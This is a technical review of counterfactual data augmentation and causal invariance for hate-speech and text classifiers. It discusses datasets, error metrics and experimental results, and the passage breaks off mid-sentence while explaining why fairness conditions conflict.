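# Counterfactual data augmentation and causal graphs for style-invariant text classifiers

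## Why classifiers of harmful text learn style

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use classifiers to sort posts for moderation, and researchers use them to measure abuse online. Many classifiers do well on posts that resemble their training data but badly on others, partly because they rely too much on a post's wording and too little on its meaning. Two families of methods are meant to correct this. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of texts to the training data. Causal graphs specify which factors influence a text and its label, and the classifier is then trained to be consistent with those relationships.

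*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) contains two posts that express much the same prejudice in different styles. One heaps sexual insults on women for asking for equal rights. In the other, the writer complains of having to do everything alone and wants a woman around to deal with the chores. Only the first contains words that a filter could look up. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) includes a tweet whose writer tells another user how much they miss them, and addresses them by a word that is an insult in most other settings. The most natural reading of the tweet is affectionate. A classifier whose hateful examples all look like the insulting post will tend to pass the post about chores and flag the affectionate tweet.

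### How a classifier comes to rely on wording

Training starts with texts that people have labelled. The program turns each text into numbers, called features. The simplest design uses one number per word, recording whether the word occurs, while a language model such as BERT computes a long list of numbers from all the words together. Adjustable weights then combine the features into a probability that the text is harmful. For each training text, the program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and shifts the weights slightly to lower that penalty. After many thousands of these steps, a feature carries weight if it helped lower the penalty, regardless of why it helped.

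Suppose a training set has 100 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, and 90 of the hateful posts and 5 of the harmless ones contain an insult. A classifier that uses only this feature learns to give posts with an insult a 95% probability of being hateful (90 of 95), and posts without one a probability just under 10% (10 of 105). The rule "flag insults" is right on 185 of the 200 posts, or 92.5%, but it gets both the post about chores and the affectionate tweet wrong. On another forum, hateful writers might prefer insinuation and friends might be rude to each other, so that 10 of 100 hateful posts and 40 of 100 harmless posts contain an insult. The same rule would be right on only 70 of those 200 posts, or 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

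Real classifiers can draw on many features, and they do not flag every rude word. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested two versions of BERT and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, on 3,728 short cases written by hand and from templates. Of its 29 tests, 18 cover different ways of expressing hate and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. All four classifiers were right on at least 98% of the harmless swearing, but on only 18.5% to 39.5% of the cases where members of a targeted group use slurs among themselves. One BERT version was right on nearly every case with two of these slurs and wrong on every case with three others, so it seems to give each slur a fixed label, with little regard to how the word is used.

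### Style, content and the causal graph

*Content* here means the part of a text's meaning that should decide the label. *Style* means how the text is worded, including its dialect, tone, explicitness and the author's habits. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label in the training data that need not hold elsewhere. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for a spurious correlation to arise. A factor must be informative about both the text and the label, and its link to the label must not be guaranteed to hold outside the training data. A link does not meet the second condition merely because its strength varies. For example, the word "boring" is more informative in a book review than in a review of a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the reviewer's opinion in both.

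Exposing a spurious correlation requires an *out-of-domain* test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. An *in-domain* test uses data from the same source, where the correlation still holds.

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly influence which others. This one is enough for most of what follows:

```
             U
           ↙   ↘
    Y ←── C     S
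           ↘   ↙
             X
```

C is the content, S the style, X the text, Y the correct label and U the source of the text, such as a platform or a community. Content and style together produce the text, and content alone settles the label. The classifier sees only X, in which C and S are mixed. (Zhao and colleagues draw a richer graph, with the writer's motivation and target as separate causes.)

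Style and label have no direct connection in the graph, but they can still correlate. One reason is a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. U is a confounder in this graph. For example, a forum may attract both more hatred and more swearing. Feder and colleagues give a medical example, in which a classifier is trained to predict diagnoses from the records of several hospitals. One hospital has more patients with the disease and also starts every record with the same standard paragraph. The classifier learns to predict the disease from that paragraph, which doesn't help at other hospitals.

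The other reason is *selection*, where the way somebody chose the texts creates a correlation. Suppose half of hateful posts and half of harmless posts are rude, so rudeness gives no information about whether a post is hateful. From 100 hateful and 900 harmless posts, a researcher collects every post that is rude, hateful or both. The collection holds 100 hateful posts, half of them rude, and 450 harmless posts, all of them rude. Every polite post in the collection is therefore hateful, which creates a strong correlation between politeness and hate that was absent from the original 1,000 posts.

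The language in a hate-speech dataset depends heavily on how its texts were collected. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) report in *Latent Hatred* that about 70% and 74% of the hateful texts contain profanity in two widely used collections built by searching for offensive terms. In their own collection, from which they removed texts with explicit keywords, the share is 3.2%. A classifier trained on the older collections will find little of the profanity it saw in training there.

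An *intervention* sets one variable, here style, and leaves the other causes of the text unchanged. A *counterfactual* is the result that would have followed from an intervention. If X(s) is the text as written in style s, then X(s′) is the text the same writer would have produced with the same content in style s′. A classifier f that ignores style satisfies f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for every pair of styles, a property called *counterfactual invariance*. Only one of the two texts exists, so counterfactual data augmentation supplies a stand-in for the other. The text and its stand-in form a *counterfactual pair*.

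### Measuring the errors

Take a classifier and 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are harmful | 60/90 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of harmful posts that the classifier flags | 60/100 = 0.60 |
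| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 for harmful posts and the F1 for harmless posts | (0.63 + 0.96)/2 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | share of harmless posts that the classifier flags | 30/900 = 3.3% |
| False negative rate | share of harmful posts that the classifier passes | 40/100 = 40% |

A third of the flags are wrong even with a false positive rate of only 3.3%, because harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones. F1 also depends on that balance, and it can be very misleading. For example, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of harmful texts in the test set, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

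| Share of harmful texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 100% |

A program that has learned nothing can thus get an F1 of 0.99. Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it averages in the F1 for harmless posts, which is zero. The two shares match experiments by Zhao and colleagues on one test set, AbuseEval. Four standard language models trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate all have a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.25. The team's own system, trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, scores 0.98, 1.00 and 0.99. To two decimals, these are the scores for flagging every post, so on their own they are no evidence that any of these classifiers could tell a harmful post from a harmless one.

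### The test sets

Besides HateCheck, four collections recur in this literature.

The **Implicit Hate Corpus**, collected by ElSherief and colleagues, contains tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups, labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. Implicit hate is hate expressed in coded or indirect language. In the version used in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), about 62% of the 21,480 tweets are not hateful, 33% are implicit hate and 5% are explicit hate. HateSonar and Perspective, two existing detectors trained on explicit hate, reached F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.55 at separating implicit hate from non-hateful tweets, compared with 0.69 for a BERT model trained on the corpus. Style explains only part of that gap. BERT was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, and ElSherief and colleagues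 put HateSonar at a disadvantage by using it to filter the data and removing the tweets it classed as offensive.

IsHate, the dataset in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), combines 29,116 messages from seven earlier datasets. Of these, 11,247 are labeled hateful, and only 1,238 of the hateful messages are labeled implicit. DeBERTa, the best model trained without extra data, reached an F1 of 0.85 on explicit hate and 0.44 on implicit hate. One of the seven sources is the Implicit Hate Corpus, so the two test sets are not independent. The label "implicit" also means different things in the two datasets. IsHate includes 617 messages that were labeled "implicit" in the older corpus, and its annotators relabeled 317 of them "explicit".

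**AbuseEval**, by Caselli and colleagues, relabels 14,100 tweets from an older collection, OLID, as explicit abuse, implicit abuse or not abusive. It includes both the OLID labels, which mark 33% of the tweets as offensive, and the new labels, which mark 21% as abusive. (The 32.9% that Zhao and colleagues report for AbuseEval is OLID's figure.) Using only a word list, and flagging every tweet that contained at least one of its 861 offensive words, gave a macro-F1 of 0.72 on OLID's labels, compared with 0.83 for the best system in a public competition. The same list scored 0.66 on the AbuseEval labels.

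Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, built the dynamically generated hate dataset, or **DynaHate**, without using any real posts. They had twenty trained annotators write texts to fool a classifier, retrained the classifier on the results, and repeated this for four rounds. This produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half the texts are minimal edits of other entries, and almost all of these edits reverse the label. The successive classifiers' accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, though the team cautions that it had steered its annotators towards much the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

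### The premise that style leaves the label alone

All the methods assume that style does not affect the correct label, so the causal graph has no arrow from style to label. If someone rewrites a post in another style but keeps the content, the correct label should stay the same.

Whether that is true depends first on the label. OLID's definition of offensive language includes any profanity, so wording alone can determine the label, and a classifier that reacts to swear words is working as intended. Caselli and colleagues required an insult aimed at somebody, so they rejected 1,713 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets. For labels like theirs, or for hate speech defined as an attack on a protected group, the premise is reasonable in most cases, but it is doubtful for sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse.

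Sarcastic wording signals that the writer means something other than the literal sentence. ElSherief and colleagues cite a tweet that professes horror at the prospect of Disney having to hire Americans. Its hostility to non-white workers is clear only to a reader who knows which group posted it. Anyone who rewrites the tweet plainly must first decide what it meant, and a wrong guess changes the content along with the tone. When three annotators labelled 100 tweets for AbuseEval, they all agreed on only 63, and irony and sarcasm were among the main causes of disagreement. Two of them judged a sarcastic remark about gun control not abusive and one judged it implicitly abusive; after discussion, they adopted the minority view. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because deciding whether a joke is hateful requires a value judgement. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*,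 a 2021 review, concludes that the perception of hate speech in general depends largely on the reader. Sarcastic text can be restyled without changing its content only if "content" means the message as a competent reader would understand it, and someone has to judge what that message is.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because their force depends on who says them to whom. Replacing the slur with a neutral word changes only the style of a harmless greeting between two members of the group, but it may turn an outsider's hateful taunt into a harmless text. The text often gives no clue to who is speaking, so dataset makers set the label by rule. HateCheck counts its reclaimed slurs as harmless. Caselli and colleagues mark such tweets as not abusive when the context is missing, partly to avoid penalising a community's dialect. Both rules are defensible, but they assign labels that can't be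 determined from the wording of a post.

Quoting abuse changes what the writer asserts, which is a matter of content, so quoted abuse threatens the premise less than it first appears to. Caselli and colleagues treat abuse inside a quotation as not abusive unless the writer shows agreement with it, and Vidgen and colleagues list quoting among the edits their annotators commonly used to turn a hateful entry into a harmless one. But a post that repeats an insult in order to condemn it shares most of its words with the insult, and three of the four classifiers in HateCheck got only 16% to 33% of such posts right. (The fourth, SiftNinja, got about 80% right, but only because it rarely flagged anything. It caught just 9% of the hateful cases.) In practice, a rewriter who means to alter only the tone may drop the quotation marks or a phrase of disapproval, and the new text then goes into the training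 data with the wrong label.

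## Edits that change the label and edits that change only the style

Counterfactual pairs are made with two kinds of edits. A *label-changing edit* changes as little of a text as possible while making the opposite label correct. For example, an editor might turn "Women are too emotional to run a company" into "Women are perfectly able to run a company", which is not sexist. A *style-changing edit* rewords the text but keeps the correct label. The same sentence might become "lol imagine a woman running a company, way too emotional", which is still sexist.

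The two texts in a label-changing pair share most of their words but have opposite labels, so a classifier that trains on both has to rely on the few words that the editor changed. In a style-changing pair, the wording differs but the label stays the same, so the differences in wording don't help the classifier predict the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, note that edits that preserve the label make a model less likely to react to irrelevant changes, while edits that reverse it make a model more likely to react to relevant ones.

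Most research on *counterfactually augmented data* (CAD) uses label-changing edits, even when the aim is to stop a classifier from relying on style. This can work because the editor leaves the style alone, so each style ends up equally common under both labels. But any content the editor leaves alone also ends up equally common under both labels, so the classifier can stop relying on that content too.

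### An example with three features

Suppose half of the texts are harmful (label +1) and half are harmless (label −1), and each text has three features with values of +1 or −1. Two features describe content and always equal the label. The third describes style, say +1 for rude and −1 for polite, and equals the label in 90% of texts. The correlation between a feature and the label is then the average of their product, which is 1 for each content feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for style.

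If we add a style-flipped copy of every text and keep the label unchanged, style agrees with the label in only 10% of the copies. The correlation between style and label is therefore −0.8 in the copies and averages out to 0 over the whole training set. Both content features still have a correlation of 1 with the label.

Suppose instead that an editor reverses the label of every text by changing only the first content feature. In the edited copies, the first feature still agrees with the label because both have flipped. The second content feature and the style keep their old values, so their correlations with the label are −1 and −0.8 in the copies and 0 over the originals and copies combined.

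| Training data | First content feature | Second content feature | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| With style-flipped copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With edits to the first content feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits to both content features at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With edits to the first feature in half the texts and to the second in the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the third row, a classifier that weights each feature by its correlation with the label would ignore both style and the second content feature. It would miss any harmful text that only the second content feature reveals. With varied edits, as in the last row, the classifier would still use both content features.

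In edited texts, it is common for a content feature to contradict the label, because changing one detail is often enough to change the label. Joshi and He give the example of a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the statement false. If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often in true and false statements, so it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

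### When incomplete edits do more harm than good

Joshi and He put this argument into a mathematical model. Each text has a vector of content features, c, and a vector of style features, s (they call them robust and spurious features). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

c = y·m + noise,  s = y·k + noise,

where m and k are the average content and style of a harmful text. A linear classifier chooses its weights to minimise the average squared difference between its output and the label. With only the original texts, it gives weight to both content and style, since both predict y.

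An edit adds a vector to the text's features and flips the label. The best edit leaves the style features s unchanged and adds −2y·m to the content features c, which shifts them by the difference between the other class's average content and that of the text's own class. A classifier trained on the original texts and these edits gives style a weight of exactly zero and gives content the weights it would have if style did not exist.

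Incomplete edits change only some of the content features. Let m₁ be the part of m that belongs to the edited features, and let a be their share of the content signal, that is, the squared length of m₁ when m has length 1. The unedited content features then lose their weight along with style. Proposition 1 compares the resulting classifier with one that had no augmentation, on test data where style is unrelated to the label. It measures error as the average squared difference from the output of the ideal classifier, which uses all the content and no style. If all the noise has variance 1 and k also has length 1, the weights are:

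| Classifier | Weights on content | Weights on style |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | m/2 | 0 |
| No augmentation | m/3 | k/3 |
| Incomplete edits | m₁/(1 + a) on edited features, 0 on the rest | 0 |

The classifier without augmentation has an error of 1/6, or about 0.17. According to the published proposition, incomplete edits increase this error whenever a, the share of the content they cover, is below (1 + √13)/6, about 0.77. However, the proof omits the covariance between the edited and the unedited content, which is not zero because both follow the label. With that term included, the error from incomplete edits is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), and the threshold drops to 1/2. Edits that cover a quarter of the content give an error of 0.30, almost twice the error without augmentation, while edits that cover three quarters reduce it to 0.07.

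### The first experiments on film reviews and inference

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to write label-changing edits of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative. The workers were asked to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and one changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

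The team then trained several classifiers on about 1,700 of the reviews and their edits. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of them: BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier with one weight per word.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
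| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

An SVM trained only on original reviews did barely better than chance on edited ones. It had learned, among other things, to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they edited a review, so in the combined data these words appear in both positive and negative reviews, and a classifier trained on that data gives them little weight. BERT did better on the edited reviews, possibly because it was pretrained on so much other text. For both classifiers, training on edited reviews in place of additional originals lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two percentage points.

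The edited reviews favour a classifier trained on edits, because the same group of workers wrote both sets of edits. BERT could tell original from edited reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits seem to have a recognisable style. Tests on other sources are better evidence. With 3,400 training reviews in both cases, BERT scored 85.1% with edits and 80.0% without on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% and 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five classifiers and the three sources, edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

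The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from SNLI, which contains 570,000. For each of the two other labels, workers wrote one version with a revised premise and one with a revised hypothesis, so every original pair had four edited versions.

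Trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, BERT classified 77.8% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly but only 44.6% of pairs with an edited premise. Trained on 8,300 pairs of which four fifths were edits, it classified 73.5% and 64.6% correctly. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, which is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A classifier given only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time, but one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs was right 60.2% of the time, and one trained on the mixed set 44.0%. Kaushik and colleagues did not test their inference classifiers on data from another source.

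### Why a classifier uses style when content is enough

In the three-feature example, content alone predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier doesn't need style. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that real classifiers use style because they measure content imperfectly. In their model, a hidden factor influences both content and style, but only content influences the label. If the classifier measures content exactly, linear regression gives style a weight of zero. If it measures content with random error, style provides some of the information about content lost to the error, so regression gives style a weight too.

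A numerical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose content and style each equal the hidden factor plus noise, the label is a number equal to content plus noise, and the hidden factor and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. If content is observed with error of variance n, regressing the label on observed content and style gives weights of 3/(3 + 2n) for content and n/(3 + 2n) for style. With no error the weights are 1 and 0, with n = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with n = 3 they are equal. Text classifiers have this kind of error even though they receive the exact words, because the features that a neural network learns from a limited sample are only a rough measure of what the words mean.

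In a label-changing edit, the editor sets the content by hand, so the content no longer depends on the hidden factor. Style then carries no information about the content or the label, even if the classifier measures content badly. Kaushik and colleagues also describe a version in which the label causes the text, and the editor writes the text that the opposite label would have produced. The edits remove the link between style and label in that version too.

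If this account is right, the words that editors change should be the ones a classifier needs to do well on new sources. The team tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 percentage points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT fits the account less well, since its accuracy on Yelp fell by 13.6 points when the other words were replaced, but it fell by 31.4 when the edited words were. The pattern did not appear when the team chose the words using automatic measures of importance. Four automatic systems for reversing a review's sentiment also produced worse training data than the human editors did.

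### A negative result on inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the out-of-domain test that had been missing for natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, separately on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested each resulting model on MNLI, which poses the same task with premises from ten other text sources.

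Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but 8,300 unedited pairs worked just as well. The team assumes, based on earlier work, that editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one. If so, there is no reason to pay for edits as training data. Edits are also repetitive because they reuse most of the original. The mixed set contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size.

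RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the mixed set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. When Joshi and He ran the same test, accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited pairs and 49.6% after training with edits. They traced the problem to the edits. Hypotheses with a negation word are already mostly contradictions in SNLI, and the edits strengthened this spurious correlation by making the proportion even higher.

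### Testing one type of edit at a time

To find out whether the incomplete edits in their model also occur in practice, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six types: replacing single words, replacing phrases, inserting words, deleting words, changing numbers or quantities, and changing negation. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of that type, and then tested it on every type. The comparison model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. These are the average accuracies over five different samples of the training data, in percent:

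| Training data | Word test | Phrase test | Insertion test | Deletion test | Quantity test | Negation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.1 | 73.8 | 71.4 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 71.7 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 57.8 |

As the model predicts, training on insertions helps on insertions and deletions, which are the same operation in reverse, and hurts on every other type of edit. It hurts most on negation, though that test has only 80 examples. Training on word replacements does not hurt on any type in this table. It appears to hurt on all five other types in Joshi and He's main results, which use a single sample of the training data, so this result depends on the sample. The harm from insertions appears in both sets of results.

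The team found similarly mixed results on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it on word replacements from 65.8% to 63.2%. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit.

Three further experiments show when this matters. With the number of training pairs fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits covered more types. When edits of a single type made up only 10% of 7,000 training pairs, they no longer did much harm, but they also helped only a little on their own type. As the training set grew, edited pairs gave better results on MNLI than unedited pairs only up to about 2,000 examples.

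### Why edits helped with reviews and not with inference

The two tasks differ in how much an editor has to change. A film review usually repeats its verdict many times, so an editor must change most of the words of praise or blame to reverse it. This is close to the row of the three-feature table where the edits change both content features. An inference hypothesis is a single short sentence, and changing one word is often enough to change its label, as in the row where the second content feature drops out. Opinion words also carry over well to other sources, since "great" and "worst" mean much the same in a hairdryer review as in a film review. The ways one sentence can contradict another are far more varied.

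The benefit of edits also depends on the classifier. Kaushik and colleagues found that edits raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by almost 17 percentage points for a small neural network trained from scratch, and by 5 for BERT. On MNLI, Joshi and He found that edits made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% with them, 59.7% without) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. This fits the idea that classifiers use style to compensate when they measure content poorly. A model with more pretraining measures content better, so it has less to gain from edits, and training on them can still make it stop using the content they leave unchanged.

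Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. The large gains on inference in 2019 were on test pairs that the same pool of workers had edited. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the mixed training set was already worse than an unedited set of the same size (73.5% against 77.8%), so Huang and colleagues' MNLI result is less surprising than it first seems.

Changing the training objective may partly correct the neglect of unedited content. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this neglect "myopia" and add two terms to the objective. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the augmented data. The other keeps the features that should not affect the label similar within each pair. They report out-of-domain gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on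 sentiment and inference tasks.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All the experiments on types of edit used BERT, RoBERTa or simpler models, which are small by today's standards. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on question answering, notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention". Recent studies more often use a large model to write the edits than to fine-tune one on them.

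In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B write edits meant to change the label, in six languages, for an inference task and a topic classification task. They added the edits to the training data of multilingual BERT. When the training data covered all six languages, English accuracy on inference rose from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, depending on which model wrote the edits, while Swahili accuracy fell from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%. Of the 36 combinations of writer, language and task, 22 improved, 13 got worse and one stayed the same. The improvements may partly come from having more training text, because the edits were added to the full original data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the declines partly to edits that changed an existing classifier's prediction but not the correct label,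 so they entered the training data with the wrong label.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that results depend on the quality of the edits. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a simply prompted model lowered accuracy on two classification datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a generator with extra training raised it on both. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Training on edits that had passed a set of checks raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual pairs. With unchecked edits from a prompted model, accuracy was 87.6% and 68.7%, respectively. As with the film reviews, the larger gain is on test pairs that resemble the training edits. None of these comparisons repeats Huang and colleagues' test, which used an equal number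 of unedited texts and a test set from another source, so it remains unclear how a current large model would do on it.

The clearest recent evidence for using both kinds of pair together comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long or neatly formatted answers, much as classifiers of harmful text react to rude words. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash improve or degrade answers in one respect at a time, such as factual accuracy. These edits work like label-changing edits, since they reverse or create a preference, and because they cover several respects in turn they resemble the last row of the three-feature table. To these the team added pairs of answers that should tie. For a tied pair whose scores differ by d, the training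 penalty is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The penalty is smallest when d = 0, so the model learns to give both answers the same score.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the system got 87.8% of comparisons right on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. On the safety questions, the system got 87.1%, the ordinary model 77.5% and the earlier method 74.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the system did worse than the earlier method on the harder chat questions.

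The team also compared several ways of making tied pairs, and all of them beat training on quality-changing edits alone. One was to paraphrase an answer, which is a style-changing edit. The best on RewardBench was to pair two existing answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answered it and only irrelevant differences remained. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing did less well because it can accidentally change the content and because it produces variation unlike that in real answers.

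## Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Augmentation needs good edits, which are hard to obtain. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to ignore style without any edited texts. They use ordinary labelled texts and a record of each text's style, such as its dialect. A classifier that ignores style must show a particular statistical pattern on such data, so training penalises departures from it. The right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and using the penalty for the wrong direction can make the classifier worse.

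### The three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues write Z for the variable that should not matter. Here Z is style, but it could be the genre of a film or the sex of a person in a story. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z. Testers often check for this by changing an irrelevant word and seeing whether the prediction changes. Feder and colleagues call this an invariance test and distinguish it from a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should flip the label. A classifier has to pass both, because one that labels every post harmless would pass every invariance test.

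Style affects too many features of a text to list, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts. Z has no effect on the *style-free part* (X_Z^⊥). The *style-only part* (X_Y^⊥) depends on Z but has no causal link to the label. The *mixed part* (X_{Y∧Z}) depends on Z and also has a causal link to the label. In a hateful post, the group under attack might belong to the style-free part and the spelling to the style-only part. A slur would belong to the mixed part, because the writer's hostility and bluntness both influence the choice of word. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it relies only on the style-free part.

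### Two graphs and two conditions

The three parts fit into two causal graphs, where Y is the label:

```
Text causes label                 Label causes text

style-free part ──→ Y             style-free part ←── Y
Z ──→ mixed part ──→ Y            Z ──→ mixed part ←── Y
Z ──→ style-only part             Z ──→ style-only part
```

Helpfulness votes on a product review fit the left-hand graph, since readers vote after reading the text. The star rating of a film review fits the right-hand graph, since the reviewer has an opinion first and writes the text to explain it. Predicting the label is called *causal* prediction in the left-hand graph and *anti-causal* prediction in the right-hand graph. In both graphs, Z and Y may also correlate because of a confounder or selection.

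Invariance concerns texts that nobody wrote, so it is impossible to check directly. But it implies one of two conditions that anyone can check on ordinary data:

- **Equal flag rates**: the classifier flags the same share of texts for every value of Z. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means "is independent of".
- **Equal error rates**: the classifier has the same recall for every value of Z, and the same false positive rate. In symbols, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where the bar means "given".

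Research on fairness calls these demographic parity and equalized odds. If the classifier outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, the whole distribution of its outputs has to match. Veitch and colleagues prove which condition every invariant classifier meets:

| Causal structure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | Equal error rates |
| Text causes label, with a confounder of Z and Y but no selection | Equal flag rates |
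| Text causes label, with selection on Z and Y but no confounder, and a purely spurious association | Equal error rates |

An association is *purely spurious* if, once the style-free part of the text and Z are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

The proof depends on how the style-free part is connected to Z. When the label causes the text, the only connection runs through the label. Rude posts may be hateful more often, but among hateful posts the style-free part has the same distribution in every style. When the text causes the label and a confounder links Z to the label, the confounder does not affect the style-free part, so that part has the same distribution in every style overall, though not among texts with the same label. If annotators are quick to call one dialect toxic, the posts they label toxic in that dialect will on average have milder content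 than toxic posts in other dialects. With selection on Z and Y, the connection again runs through the label.

### Why the two conditions conflict

If dialects A and B each have 1,000 posts, with 400 toxic posts in A and 100 in B, a perfect classifier flags 40% of the posts in A and 10% in B. It violates equal flag rates but meets equal error rates, because it catches every toxic post and flags no harmless ones in either dialect.

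If a classifier must flag the same share q of posts in both dialects, its error rate is at least |0.4 − q| in A and at least |q − 0.1| in B, because the error rate can't be smaller than the gap between the share of posts flagged and the share that is toxic. These bounds sum to at least 0.3 for any q, so the classifier errs on at least 15% of all posts. With q = 25%, it must miss at least 150 toxic posts in A and flag at least 150 harmless ones in B. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, in general, when two groups have equal flag rates, their error rates sum to at least the difference between their shares of positive labels.

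A classifier can meet both conditions only by being useless. Let r be its recall and p its false positive rate, each the same in both dialects. Equal flag rates then require

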